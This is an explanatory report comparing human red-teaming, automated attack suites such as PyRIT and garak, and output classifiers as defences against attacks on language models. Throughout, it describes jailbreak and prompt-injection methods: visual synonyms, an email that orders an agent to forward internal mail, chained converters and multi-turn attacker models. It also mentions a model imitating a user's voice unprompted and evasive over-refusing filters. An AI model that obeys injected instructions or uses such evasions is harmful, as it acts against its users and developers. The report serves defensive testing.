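# Human red-teaming, automated attack suites and output classifiers compared as defences against attacks on language models

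## What the three approaches are and what each is for

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue and answer text. Public chatbots run on such models. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, but people can sometimes get the help anyway by phrasing a request cleverly. Developers have three main defences against this deliberate misuse, and they often use all of them at once.

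In *human red-teaming*, people attack a system on purpose, with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. An *automated attack suite* is software that sends many attacks to a model and scores the replies without a person involved. An *output classifier* judges a model's response and can block it before it reaches the user. The classifier can be a separate model or a probe, which is a small detector that reads the main model's internal signals.

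The three approaches do two different jobs, so asking which works best conflates them. Human red-teamers and automated attack suites find weaknesses, but this protects nobody until someone fixes them. An output classifier blocks harmful replies while people are using the product, even if no one at the company has seen the attack before. But its output doesn't show which harmful replies it missed, because it scored those replies as harmless.

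Definitions of red-teaming differ on whether it includes fixing the problems found. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harms and threats. This definition, which *STAR* (2024) adopts, doesn't include fixing them. The narrower definition is more useful for a comparison because finding a weakness and fixing it are separate tasks, each requiring its own resources.

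### One chatbot, one day

Suppose a company offers a free chatbot for homework, recipes and general questions, and the chatbot must not help anyone make dangerous chemicals.

On Tuesday morning, a chemist whom the company has hired as a tester starts testing the chatbot. She asks for something forbidden, gets a refusal, wonders what triggered it, and tries another approach. Most of her attempts fail, but around noon she gets a reply that she recognises as real help. A tester who didn't know chemistry might have overlooked it, or been impressed earlier by a confident answer that was nonsense. She writes down what she tried, how the chatbot replied and how serious the reply is. Her testing does not itself make the chatbot any less vulnerable.

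Meanwhile, an automated suite is running on a server. It combines 40 forbidden questions with 25 known ways of disguising a question and sends the resulting 1,000 messages to the model. A scoring program marks each reply as harmful or harmless, and by lunchtime it has recorded 30 failures. The company can run the same test next week to see whether the number has changed, which is hard to do with the chemist's morning of testing. But the suite never tried the chemist's idea because nobody had put it on the list. Like the chemist's findings, the suite's results don't protect anyone until the company acts on them.

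While the public uses a chatbot, an output classifier checks every reply before the user sees it. If a user tricks the model into starting a forbidden answer and the classifier's score is above the company's threshold, the user gets an apology instead. If the score is below the threshold, the user gets the forbidden answer, and nothing in the log looks unusual.

On Wednesday the company starts repairs. It can train the model further on the chemist's conversation, add similar replies to the classifier's training data, or remove a feature that the trick relied on. Then it has to test again. The chemist tries variations on her original wording, because a patch that blocks only that wording fixes very little. The company also adds her trick to the suite as a 26th disguise, so that every later version of the chatbot is tested against it, and checks that students can still get help with ordinary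 chemistry homework.

Real developers work in much this way. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers of the image generator DALL-E found "visual synonyms" that got past its defences against sexual images, and how OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. It also describes turning testers' findings into automated tests for later models. Red-teaming captures the risks of one moment, as OpenAI noted in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), so the cycle has to continue as the models change.

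Ganguli and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers in the United States hold conversations with AI assistants and try to make them behave badly. Of the 38,961 attacks, 17,739 went to a single large model whose only protection was a set of example conversations showing good behaviour. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The team used these choices to train another model to score replies for harm, then used the scores in two ways to make the assistant less harmful. One was to reward the assistant for less harmful replies during further training. The other was to filter its replies, so that it wrote sixteen and the worker saw only the two that scored as least harmful.

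Workers attacked the repaired versions too. The filtered assistant was the hardest to attack at every model size, though largely because it gave evasive answers. The retrained one became harder to attack as model size increased. Example conversations alone gave almost no protection, although earlier tests with fixed questions had made them look effective. These 2022 models are long obsolete, but the filter is an early form of today's output classifiers, which draw similar complaints about evasiveness.

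### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The chemist found a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Hers worked on one question. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. It is much more worrying because whoever has it can keep using it on new requests. Studies set different thresholds for "most", so a jailbreak that counts as universal in one study may not in another.

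In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to some address. When a user asks an AI agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

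A classifier that detects dangerous chemistry would not flag any of this, because forwarding mail is ordinary. Anthropic therefore adds probes that check incoming material for planted instructions, and its coding tool has a further classifier that blocks risky actions before they are carried out.

Terms for these attacks vary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, lists "prompt injection" and "indirect prompt injection" as separate entries. The hidden email is an indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy classifies plain "prompt injection" under misuse, where jailbreaks also belong.

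Either sort of attack can be static or adaptive. A *static attack* is fixed in advance and does not change with the target's replies, like the 25 disguises in the invented suite. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the attack based on the target's replies or defences, as the chemist did all morning. Software can also run adaptive attacks, by using a second language model that rewrites its message after each refusal. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for such tests, can run both static and adaptive attacks.

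### What the percentages mean

The usual result of an attack test is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or of scenarios in which an attack works. The choice between attempts and scenarios matters a great deal. In the invented suite, 30 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, so the rate per attempt is 3%. The rate per scenario treats each of the 40 forbidden questions as one scenario, and counts it as a success for the attacker if any of its 25 attempts succeeds. That rate is 50% if the 30 successes are spread over 20 questions, but only 5% if they are all on two questions.

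The gap is just as wide in real tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran an automated prompt-injection attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and that the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Switching on the probes for planted instructions cut the success rate by more than three quarters, to 2.05% of attempts, but cut the number of scenarios with at least one success by less than half, to 18. The rate per attempt is more useful to a defender who expects one careless try, and the scenario count is more useful to one who expects a patient attacker.

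Static and adaptive tests of the same model can also give very different impressions. Gray Swan has a benchmark of 1,804 fixed injection attacks, selected from those submitted in public competitions. On its coding scenarios, an attacker with fifteen tries had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1, again without the probes. The ratio between this result and the adaptive one isn't meaningful, because the scenarios and the number of tries differ. The attacking program in the adaptive test had also trained on the scenarios used in that test, which Anthropic calls deliberately permissive because real attackers seldom get to practise on the target's exact setting. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.3% would think the problem was nearly solved, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

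Every such rate depends on a *scorer*, the rule, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded, and usually on a *scoring rubric*, the written criteria the scorer applies. There is no standard rubric. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point out that success can mean that the model did not openly refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that the answer served the harmful purpose. When they rebuilt published attacks for their own benchmark, they could not always reproduce the published rates, and they give varying definitions of success as one reason. Their own rubric has two scales, one for whether a reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help, because a model can condemn something and then explain how to do it.

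Two other numbers measure how well a classifier works. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose the chatbot company collects 500 replies that experts have judged harmful and 20,000 that they have judged harmless. If the classifier flags 475 of the harmful replies and 100 of the harmless ones, its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. Even at that low rate, it would block 5,000 harmless replies on a day when the chatbot gives a million of them.

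The company can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes this trade-off for a classifier used as a scorer, where a lower threshold misses fewer harmful replies but raises more false alarms. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work.

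Calculating recall also depends on somebody having already labelled those 500 replies. Live traffic has no such labels, so the company cannot calculate what share of the harm it caught unless people look for the harm it missed, which is the practical reason a company with a good classifier still pays the chemist.

### Lists of attacks and lists of harms

An *attack taxonomy* lists the methods people use to attack models, while a *harm taxonomy* lists the kinds of content or help that count as harmful. The two are easy to confuse because a phrase like "covers eleven categories" could refer to either. Maple and colleagues treat them as independent, since people can use one method for any harmful purpose and can pursue one purpose by many methods.

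Their benchmark is a suite built on exactly this grid. It covers eleven categories of harm, from violent crime to privacy, with 24 plain requests in each. The methods come from a taxonomy of jailbreaks that fit into a single message, with eight categories divided into seventeen mechanisms. They implemented twelve attacks and reported on eleven. Eight models that anyone can download gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones. Since the underlying requests are the same, the difference of 7.57 percentage points is roughly the effect of the disguise. The estimate is rough because three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues cannot tell whether those models were robust, failed to understand the disguised request, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

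A suite is limited mainly by its attack taxonomy. Its operator can easily test a new harm by swapping in new requests, but the suite doesn't cover attack methods that nobody has listed. Maple and colleagues test only known classes of attack. They cover at least one mechanism in each of the eight categories, but not all seventeen mechanisms, and they leave out attacks that unfold over several messages. A good result on their benchmark is little evidence of resistance to the attacks it omits.

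A classifier is limited more by its harm taxonomy than by a lack of information about attack methods. It judges the reply, so it can block an answer about a forbidden chemical without any information about how the user obtained that answer. But if the company's list of harms leaves out a class of dangerous substances, the classifier may well pass an answer about them even when the user asked directly.

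An automated suite with no chemistry questions doesn't test how the model handles chemistry. Some attacks get the model to write its answer in code or cipher, and an output classifier may then fail to recognise a subject on its list. Human testers can try attacks and subjects that neither the suite nor the classifier covers, but they are limited by their knowledge and time.

### Where the approaches came from

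*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to the 1960s, when the US military simulated Soviet moves. Computer security adopted the idea, and companies began hiring people to break into their own networks. The turning point for language models was 2022. That February, Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot. A smaller model scored the replies and judged 18,444 of them offensive, or 3.7% of attempts. When they trained the attacking model to provoke more such replies, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the same word. They presented the method as a complement to manual testing and said it would not find every failure. The crowdworker study by Ganguli and colleagues followed within the year. It did by hand what DeepMind had automated,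 on a far larger scale than earlier manual tests.

Classifiers that guard against dangerous knowledge came into wider use later. In early 2025, Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. By September 2026, such safeguards separated two of the company's products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with identical weights. The public gets Fable, with strict safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and vetted users get Mythos, with looser ones. When the classifiers flag a request to Fable, an older model usually answers instead. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, they flagged requests so consistently that Fable performed almost exactly like the older model.

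## What practitioners report about human red-teaming

Most public knowledge of human red-teaming comes from the people who do it or pay for it. OpenAI and Microsoft have described their methods at length. A few researchers have interviewed testers at other organisations, who gave less favourable accounts.

### A campaign step by step

OpenAI has brought in outside testers since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues divide a red-teaming campaign into four steps: choosing the testers, deciding which versions of the model they will see, giving them instructions and an interface, and turning their findings into tests. One example is the 2024 campaign for GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak.

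OpenAI recruits testers based on guesses about what might go wrong. Its staff look at early test results, problems with earlier models and the uses they expect, and ask who might suffer harm and who might cause it. For GPT-4 they gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 they focused more on misinformation and bias. The outside testers can then suggest other risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 people from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o. Their fields ranged from chemistry and law to child safety.

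Every choice of which model version to red-team has a drawback. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but the findings may be obsolete before anyone can act on them, while testing the released product shows exactly what users will meet, but only once they are already using it. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in four phases between early March and late June 2024. Ten testers held single exchanges with an unfinished model, then 30 worked on a version with early safeguards and 65 on one with better safeguards. In the last phase, 65 testers talked to near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app.

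Testers looking for new kinds of risk often get open-ended instructions and explore as they like, whereas a more structured campaign specifies the subjects and the sort of attacker to imitate. The interface also affects how people test. Testers who use the ordinary app tend to behave like ordinary users, and those with programming access can send messages by script. OpenAI has also built a platform that shows several replies side by side with set questions about them, which gives tidier data but leaves testers less freedom to explore.

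For each finding, the tester records the prompt and the reply, the kind of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for it. OpenAI then has to decide whether the reply breaks one of its policies. If no policy covers the case, OpenAI must write one or change how it wants the model to behave.

The last step in human red-teaming is to turn the findings into repeatable tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used some of their prompts as examples from which GPT-4 wrote many similar ones. It then used a classifier to check whether the language model that passes prompts to the image generator refused or rewrote each bad request.

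### Failures that nobody had listed

During the GPT-4o tests, the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI already knew from an earlier voice generator that fraudsters might want to clone voices, but Ahmad and colleagues count the unprompted imitation as a novel risk. A person could find it by listening and noticing something odd, without devising an ingenious attack. Most of OpenAI's automated voice tests scored the written transcript, and such tests would have missed the imitation because a transcript reads the same whoever is speaking.

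OpenAI responded by building an output classifier that checks speech as the model generates it and cuts off the reply if the voice doesn't match the preset one. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 96% of its alarms were correct in English and 95% in other languages, where OpenAI says the classifier ended more conversations than necessary.

Testers got past DALL-E's safeguards with "visual synonyms", which are innocent words or phrases that produce a forbidden picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the example of asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. A filter on requests doesn't catch this wording, but a person can find it by picturing the result and working backwards. Testers had found this weakness in DALL-E 2, and OpenAI had strengthened the defences, yet an early version of DALL-E 3 had the same weakness a year later. OpenAI concluded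 that a filter on requests needs other layers behind it, including a classifier that checks the finished image.

Other findings needed specialist knowledge. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, a common way of representing data as plain characters. This skill is harmless in itself but could be used to hide information. OpenAI went on to test whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it. For the o1 models of 2024, OpenAI had scientists judge the models' help with biological experiments, which a layperson could hardly have done.

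### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from those operations. The team adopted automation because it had too many products to test by hand. It also makes PyRIT, the open-source attack toolkit, so it had no reason to disparage automation.

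The team uses a software tool, PyRIT, to run attacks in large numbers. PyRIT can generate variations on a prompt, carry out attacks over several messages and score the replies. It can also repeat an attack many times, which matters because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. People decide which risks are worth testing, combine weaknesses in different parts of a product, and recognise harms that no benchmark includes. The team also found that simple attacks written by people often worked as well as attacks that software optimises mathematically, which usually require full access to the model.

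In one Microsoft case study, testers played distressed chatbot users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental-health advice or spoke of harming themselves. These conversations involved no attacker, and whether a reply was acceptable could depend on everything the user had said before. Microsoft was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling safe behaviour from risky behaviour, so the scoring rubric that an automated suite needs before it can start was not yet settled.

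Another case study combined human judgement with repetition. Testers wrote prompts asking an image generator for scenes with, for example, a secretary and a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. One picture of a male boss would not show a pattern, so they generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the genders by hand.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models adequate for scoring simple matters such as hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team called in specialists. They were judging the models of 2024, and today's are far more capable. Their broader view, that automation widens coverage but misses context, also appears in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), which draws it from studies of red-teaming practice. Microsoft's lessons give no count of what people found that PyRIT did not, so the claim that people are "crucial" rests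 on professional experience.

### What testers say in interviews

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. Of the 15 in the main part of the study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One participant used ChatGPT to rewrite scarce examples of misinformation into many variants, and his whole team adopted the idea.

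These testers often worked under conditions that wasted their judgement. Eleven said that testing began only after the software was built, and four said that it sometimes began just before release, when a serious finding is expensive to fix. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders should win. Another described getting into the back end of a weather-prediction system through a flaw that the defending team could not repair, after which angry managers ordered the attacks to stop. A tester at a social media company spent his time checking for words on an assigned list, and software could do most of that work.

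One interviewee thought that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults where the training suggests they might be, and become less creative. This is a reason to use outside testers, though they have blind spots too.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. All had a background in computer science, and fifteen were doctoral students. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Nineteen studied only attacks that fit into a single message, although several participants knew that a model may refuse a blunt request and then comply over a longer conversation.

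The practitioners also had trouble deciding what counted as a successful attack. Two were unsure whether printing a pop song's lyrics broke copyright. Another hesitated over questions about cannabis because the law differed between his home country and his host country. Sometimes a model appeared to explain how to build a bomb but the instructions were fictional, and it was unclear whether the model's willingness to answer was enough or the help had to be usable. People can use their judgement in such cases, but they won't necessarily agree.

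Both interview studies are small, and their participants volunteered. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people, and only three of the 22 who accepted worked in industry. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but they can't show what share of companies have them.

### Recruitment and repeatability

A red-teaming campaign finds the problems its testers are equipped to notice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites earlier research that most testers employed by companies have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics. *STAR* counts personal experience as expertise, alongside professional training. It assigns half of the attacks aimed at a demographic group to members of that group and half to outsiders, so that researchers can measure how the choice of testers affects the results.

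The instructions given to testers also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and divided it into categories. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two teams could test the same system for the same kind of harm under almost entirely different instructions.

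Feffer and colleagues tested how much red-teaming instructions affect the success of attacks. They took the instructions from five real human red-teaming exercises and rewrote them into 45 versions that named different harms with varying precision. They gave each version to the same AI attacker, which used the same method throughout, and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Naming a harm very broadly or very specifically worked better than anything in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm.

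Because the attacker was a language model, the size of these effects may not carry over to people. But the simulation left out differences in human testers' skill, patience and mood, so human campaigns are probably no easier to repeat. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a red-teaming result without seeing the testers' instructions. This also applies to automated attackers, since their instructions come from a person too.

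### The cost in money, time and distress

Ahmad and colleagues say that external red-teaming takes a lot of time and money, though they give no figures, and warn that smaller organisations may not manage it at scale. Reading the results can be as hard as producing them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had helped run a competition with more than two million chats, far too many to hire people to read. The work also gets harder as models improve, because safer models take more effort to break and judging more knowledgeable models requires more expertise.

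Red-teaming can harm the people who do it. In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or generated harmful content for a living, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). The nine red-teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material, well below the 30 to 40 hours that 61% of all respondents reported. But red-teamers have to produce the material as well as look at it. One became immersed in white-supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers write. Some testers could feel worse about causing harmful replies as they got better at getting them.

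Psychologists call this kind of distress *moral injury*, or harm from acting against one's own values. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) likewise distinguishes red-teaming from content moderation because testers take on a role and create the distressing material with the model. There is still little evidence on how common the harm is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on it, and nine survey respondents from 2023 are too few to settle the question.

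Discomfort may also affect what a campaign finds. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 red-teamers thought aloud while writing characters for an AI attacker to adopt. They were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content when they wrote in the first person. A real attacker may not share that reluctance, so a tester who stops early could miss a weakness.

Employers vary in the psychological support they offer. All the respondents in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. Most companies described to Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support, and one tester's employer left staff to look after their own mental health. Microsoft's team recommends letting testers step away when they need to. Automation can also help a little, as one tester told Zhang and colleagues that sending prompts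 from a prepared list was easier because the words were somebody else's.

### Outsiders with nowhere to report

Independent testers also find jailbreaks, and they often have no safe way to report them. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

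Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, that route was a bug bounty, a scheme that pays selected researchers for flaws they find. Participants had to sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's covered even flaws it had already fixed. It was unclear whether a participant could warn another developer whose model had the same flaw. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for developers, so both authors have a stake in how companies treat testers.

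Companies that accept reports grade them by their own rubrics, which are often unpublished, and have a reason to play down the severity. Anthropic has one channel that is more open, for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement. Reporters can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

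Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed lets attackers use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful replies confidential, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let finders inform governments and other developers, and they want companies to publish their grading rubrics and accept reports all year.

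In the long run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has handled flaws in ordinary software in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it works only if developers choose to respond. Google has objected to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, arguing that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

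### What a case report can establish

A case report can prove that a kind of failure exists, as one recording of GPT-4o speaking in a tester's voice does, but it can't show how common the failure is. OpenAI called the imitations rare but gave no number of conversations, and a rate among testers on unfinished versions would not have been the rate among users. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a prompt that has produced a harmful reply may not do so again, and that its success doesn't show whether similar prompts would work.

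Published cases are also a selected sample, because companies choose which ones to describe, confidentiality agreements keep others private, and testers can't report serious flaws they overlooked. Even a long list of discoveries therefore doesn't show how often human testers miss flaws.

These cases also don't show that an automated attacker would have missed the same problems, because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft reports giving one the same model and the same amount of time. In late 2024 OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known tactics or invented new ones that did not work, so humans plausibly had an advantage then. A current language model could probably suggest many visual synonyms. Software that analysed GPT-4o's audio could also have caught the imitated voice if someone had thought to make it check who was speaking.

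## How automated attack suites are built and what they leave out

An automated attack suite, like OpenAI's transcript tests, checks only what someone has set it up to check. The code and documentation for PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, are public, so readers can see where such limits come from.

Microsoft's AI red team began PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts and released it in February 2024. In the announcement, Microsoft said the team had used it to test a Copilot system, one of the company's AI assistants, by picking one category of harm, generating several thousand prompts and scoring the replies in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft didn't report how many weaknesses the prompts exposed, and it added that testers often still needed to probe by hand for blind spots.

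The toolkit has since changed a good deal, reaching version 1.2.1 by early December 2026. Microsoft's project page, *PyRIT*, describes three ways to use it: a scanner that runs prepared tests from the command line, a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand, and a programming framework for building new tests. Older guides can be confusing because Microsoft has renamed several components. The "orchestrators" of 2024 are now "attacks", and version 1.0 renamed "strategies" as "techniques". A review by the consultancy Rubinlake, also titled *PyRIT*, dates version 1.0 to 24 July 2026.

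### The components

In its guide to the architecture, Microsoft compares the components to Lego bricks, because a tester can usually swap one without rebuilding the others.

The *target* is whatever receives the prompt, usually a language model or a complete product. PyRIT can reach these through a programming interface, a web request or an automated browser. A target can also be a place to store files, so a prompt injection test might first target an online storage account and then a model that reads from it.

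*Datasets* hold what the tester wants to try. Early versions used the same kind of record for several things, but version 0.10 separated objectives from prompts, according to Microsoft's *Releases*. An objective is the result the tester wants, and a prompt is one message that might produce it. One objective can have hundreds of prompts, so separating the two helps testers measure success per attempt separately from success per objective.

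*Converters* change a prompt's form. They can translate it, put it into a Word document, lay it over an image or rephrase it a hundred times. Testers can also chain them, so that one converter's output becomes the next one's input.

An *attack* puts the other components together and runs them in order. A single-turn attack sends one message and scores the reply. A multi-turn attack continues the conversation, often using a second language model, called the attacker model, to write each new message based on the last reply.

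*Scorers* judge the result. Microsoft's *Scoring* describes two general types, one that answers a yes-or-no question about a reply and one that rates it on a scale. The yes-or-no type usually decides whether an attack succeeded. *Memory* stores the prompts, replies and scores in a database. The tester can read them later, and a multi-turn attack needs them during the run because each new message has to fit the conversation so far.

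### One objective from start to finish

Suppose a public library has a chatbot that recommends books. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the murderer in any detective novel, and a tester wants to know whether readers can get the name out of it anyway. Before the run, the tester makes these choices:

| Component | The tester's choice |
|---|---|
| Target | A test copy of the chatbot, reached by web request |
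| Objective | Get the chatbot to name the murderer in one particular novel |
| Attack | A conversation of at most three turns |
| Attacker model | A second language model, with written instructions on how to pursue an objective |
| Converter | Translation of each message into French |
| Scorer | A third model, which answers one question: does the reply name the murderer? |
| Memory | A database on the tester's own computer |

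Microsoft's *Red Teaming Attack (Multi-Turn)* uses all of these settings except the converter and the database, and its sample conversation also has a limit of three turns.

PyRIT then passes the objective to the attacker model, which writes an opening message. The converter translates the message and PyRIT sends it to the chatbot, which declines and suggests reading the book. The scorer returns "false". The attacker model receives the chatbot's reply and writes a second message that approaches the subject differently. This time the chatbot names the murderer, the scorer returns "true", and PyRIT ends the conversation and records a success. If all three turns had failed, PyRIT would have recorded a failure.

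During the run, software decided only how to word each message and whether each reply counted. The tester had made all the other decisions, some of which take skill. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, notes in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) that many established models refuse to write attack prompts, so testers may have to search for one that will. Microsoft's own examples of multi-turn attacks use a version of GPT-4o labelled "unsafe".

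The scorer's question needs care, because a scorer that doesn't have the right answer may count it as a success when the chatbot confidently names the wrong character. According to Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer*, scorers that give a number tend to rate a plain refusal as harmful because it mentions the forbidden subject, and the remedy is to combine them with a separate check for refusals. To measure such errors, Microsoft (2026) has collected several hundred hand-graded replies.

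### Three kinds of automation

The simplest suites send a fixed list of attacks, such as Gray Swan's 1,804 prompt injections. Every model gets the same test, so the results are easy to compare between models and over time. But the list leaves out any attack invented later, and developers can train a model to resist the listed attacks without making it safer against others.

Other suites recombine known techniques. With ten converters, a tester can apply one, two or three different ones in sequence and get 820 versions of every prompt. Some may work even if the model resists each converter on its own, so testers can find weaknesses that no list contains. A larger collection, such as FAR.AI's toolkit of 67 techniques, gives far more combinations, but every combination is still built from techniques already in the collection.

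Software can also learn which techniques to pick. Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* describes a scan that tries untested techniques first, then usually picks the one with the highest success rate so far. By default, it picks at random one time in five, in case another technique has become a better choice. It stops attacking an objective once a technique succeeds. With ten techniques and 100 objectives, trying everything would take 1,000 attacks, while the adaptive scan takes at most 300 at its default limit of three attempts per objective. However, the tester learns of only one way to reach each objective when there may be several.

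Microsoft's documentation includes a sample run with seven objectives against GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The model answered one of the seven when they were sent as plain requests and six when they were disguised. The run counted any response other than a refusal as a success. The tester allowed up to five attempts at each objective but restricted the scan to single-turn techniques, and only two were available. When both failed on the last objective, the scan had no techniques left and stopped with three attempts unused.

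The printed summary of that run gives an overall success rate of 46%. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the plain requests, the individual disguised attempts and the final result for each objective. The disguised attacks alone succeeded in 43% of attempts and on 86% of objectives.

An attacker model that generates each message in response to the target's last reply, like the one in the library test, can follow up on a refusal with a message that differs from anything on a list. Some developers also train the attacker on the results of earlier attacks. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022, but their most successful attacker became very repetitive.

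PyRIT can run all three kinds. The adaptive scan uses results only to choose which item to take from the pool, so its reach is comparable to that of recombination.

### PyRIT and garak

Another widely used tool is garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces it for teams that want to test a model straight away on hardware they already own. The user points garak at the model and runs "probes", prepared tests for particular weaknesses such as prompt injection.

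PyRIT began more as a toolkit for building tests, but it now overlaps with garak. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists ready-made scenarios that bundle techniques, datasets and scoring, on subjects including jailbreaks, scams and information leaks. One family of scenarios comes from garak, and Rubinlake reports that version 1.0 added more garak techniques. A team with a standard chatbot can get useful results from either tool in an afternoon. PyRIT's framework is more useful for an unusual product, though the Cloud Security Alliance warns that beginners may find its many options daunting.

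With both tools, a person configures the test in advance. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an alternative from the security company Dreadnode, in which the tester states the goal in ordinary language and an AI agent assembles the test, runs it and reports the results. This saves the tester work and leaves more of the decisions to a model, but the tester still has to think of the goal.

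### How the design limits the findings

Suppose a library's chatbot has been told not to reveal the murderer in a mystery novel, but does so for anyone who uploads a photograph of the book's cover. An attack suite that has only text techniques will miss this flaw, whether it sends a hundred messages or a million. Sending more messages makes the test more thorough only for the kinds of attack that somebody has implemented.

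The scorer also limits which failures the suite detects. Suppose that in the second turn the chatbot withholds the murderer's name but reveals what another reader has borrowed. This is a much worse failure than a spoiled novel. But the scorer checks only whether the reply names the murderer, so it returns "false", and the final report may show that the chatbot resisted every attack. The reply is still in PyRIT's memory, where a person could find it. In a run of several thousand prompts, though, people are likely to read mainly the conversations that the scorer flagged.

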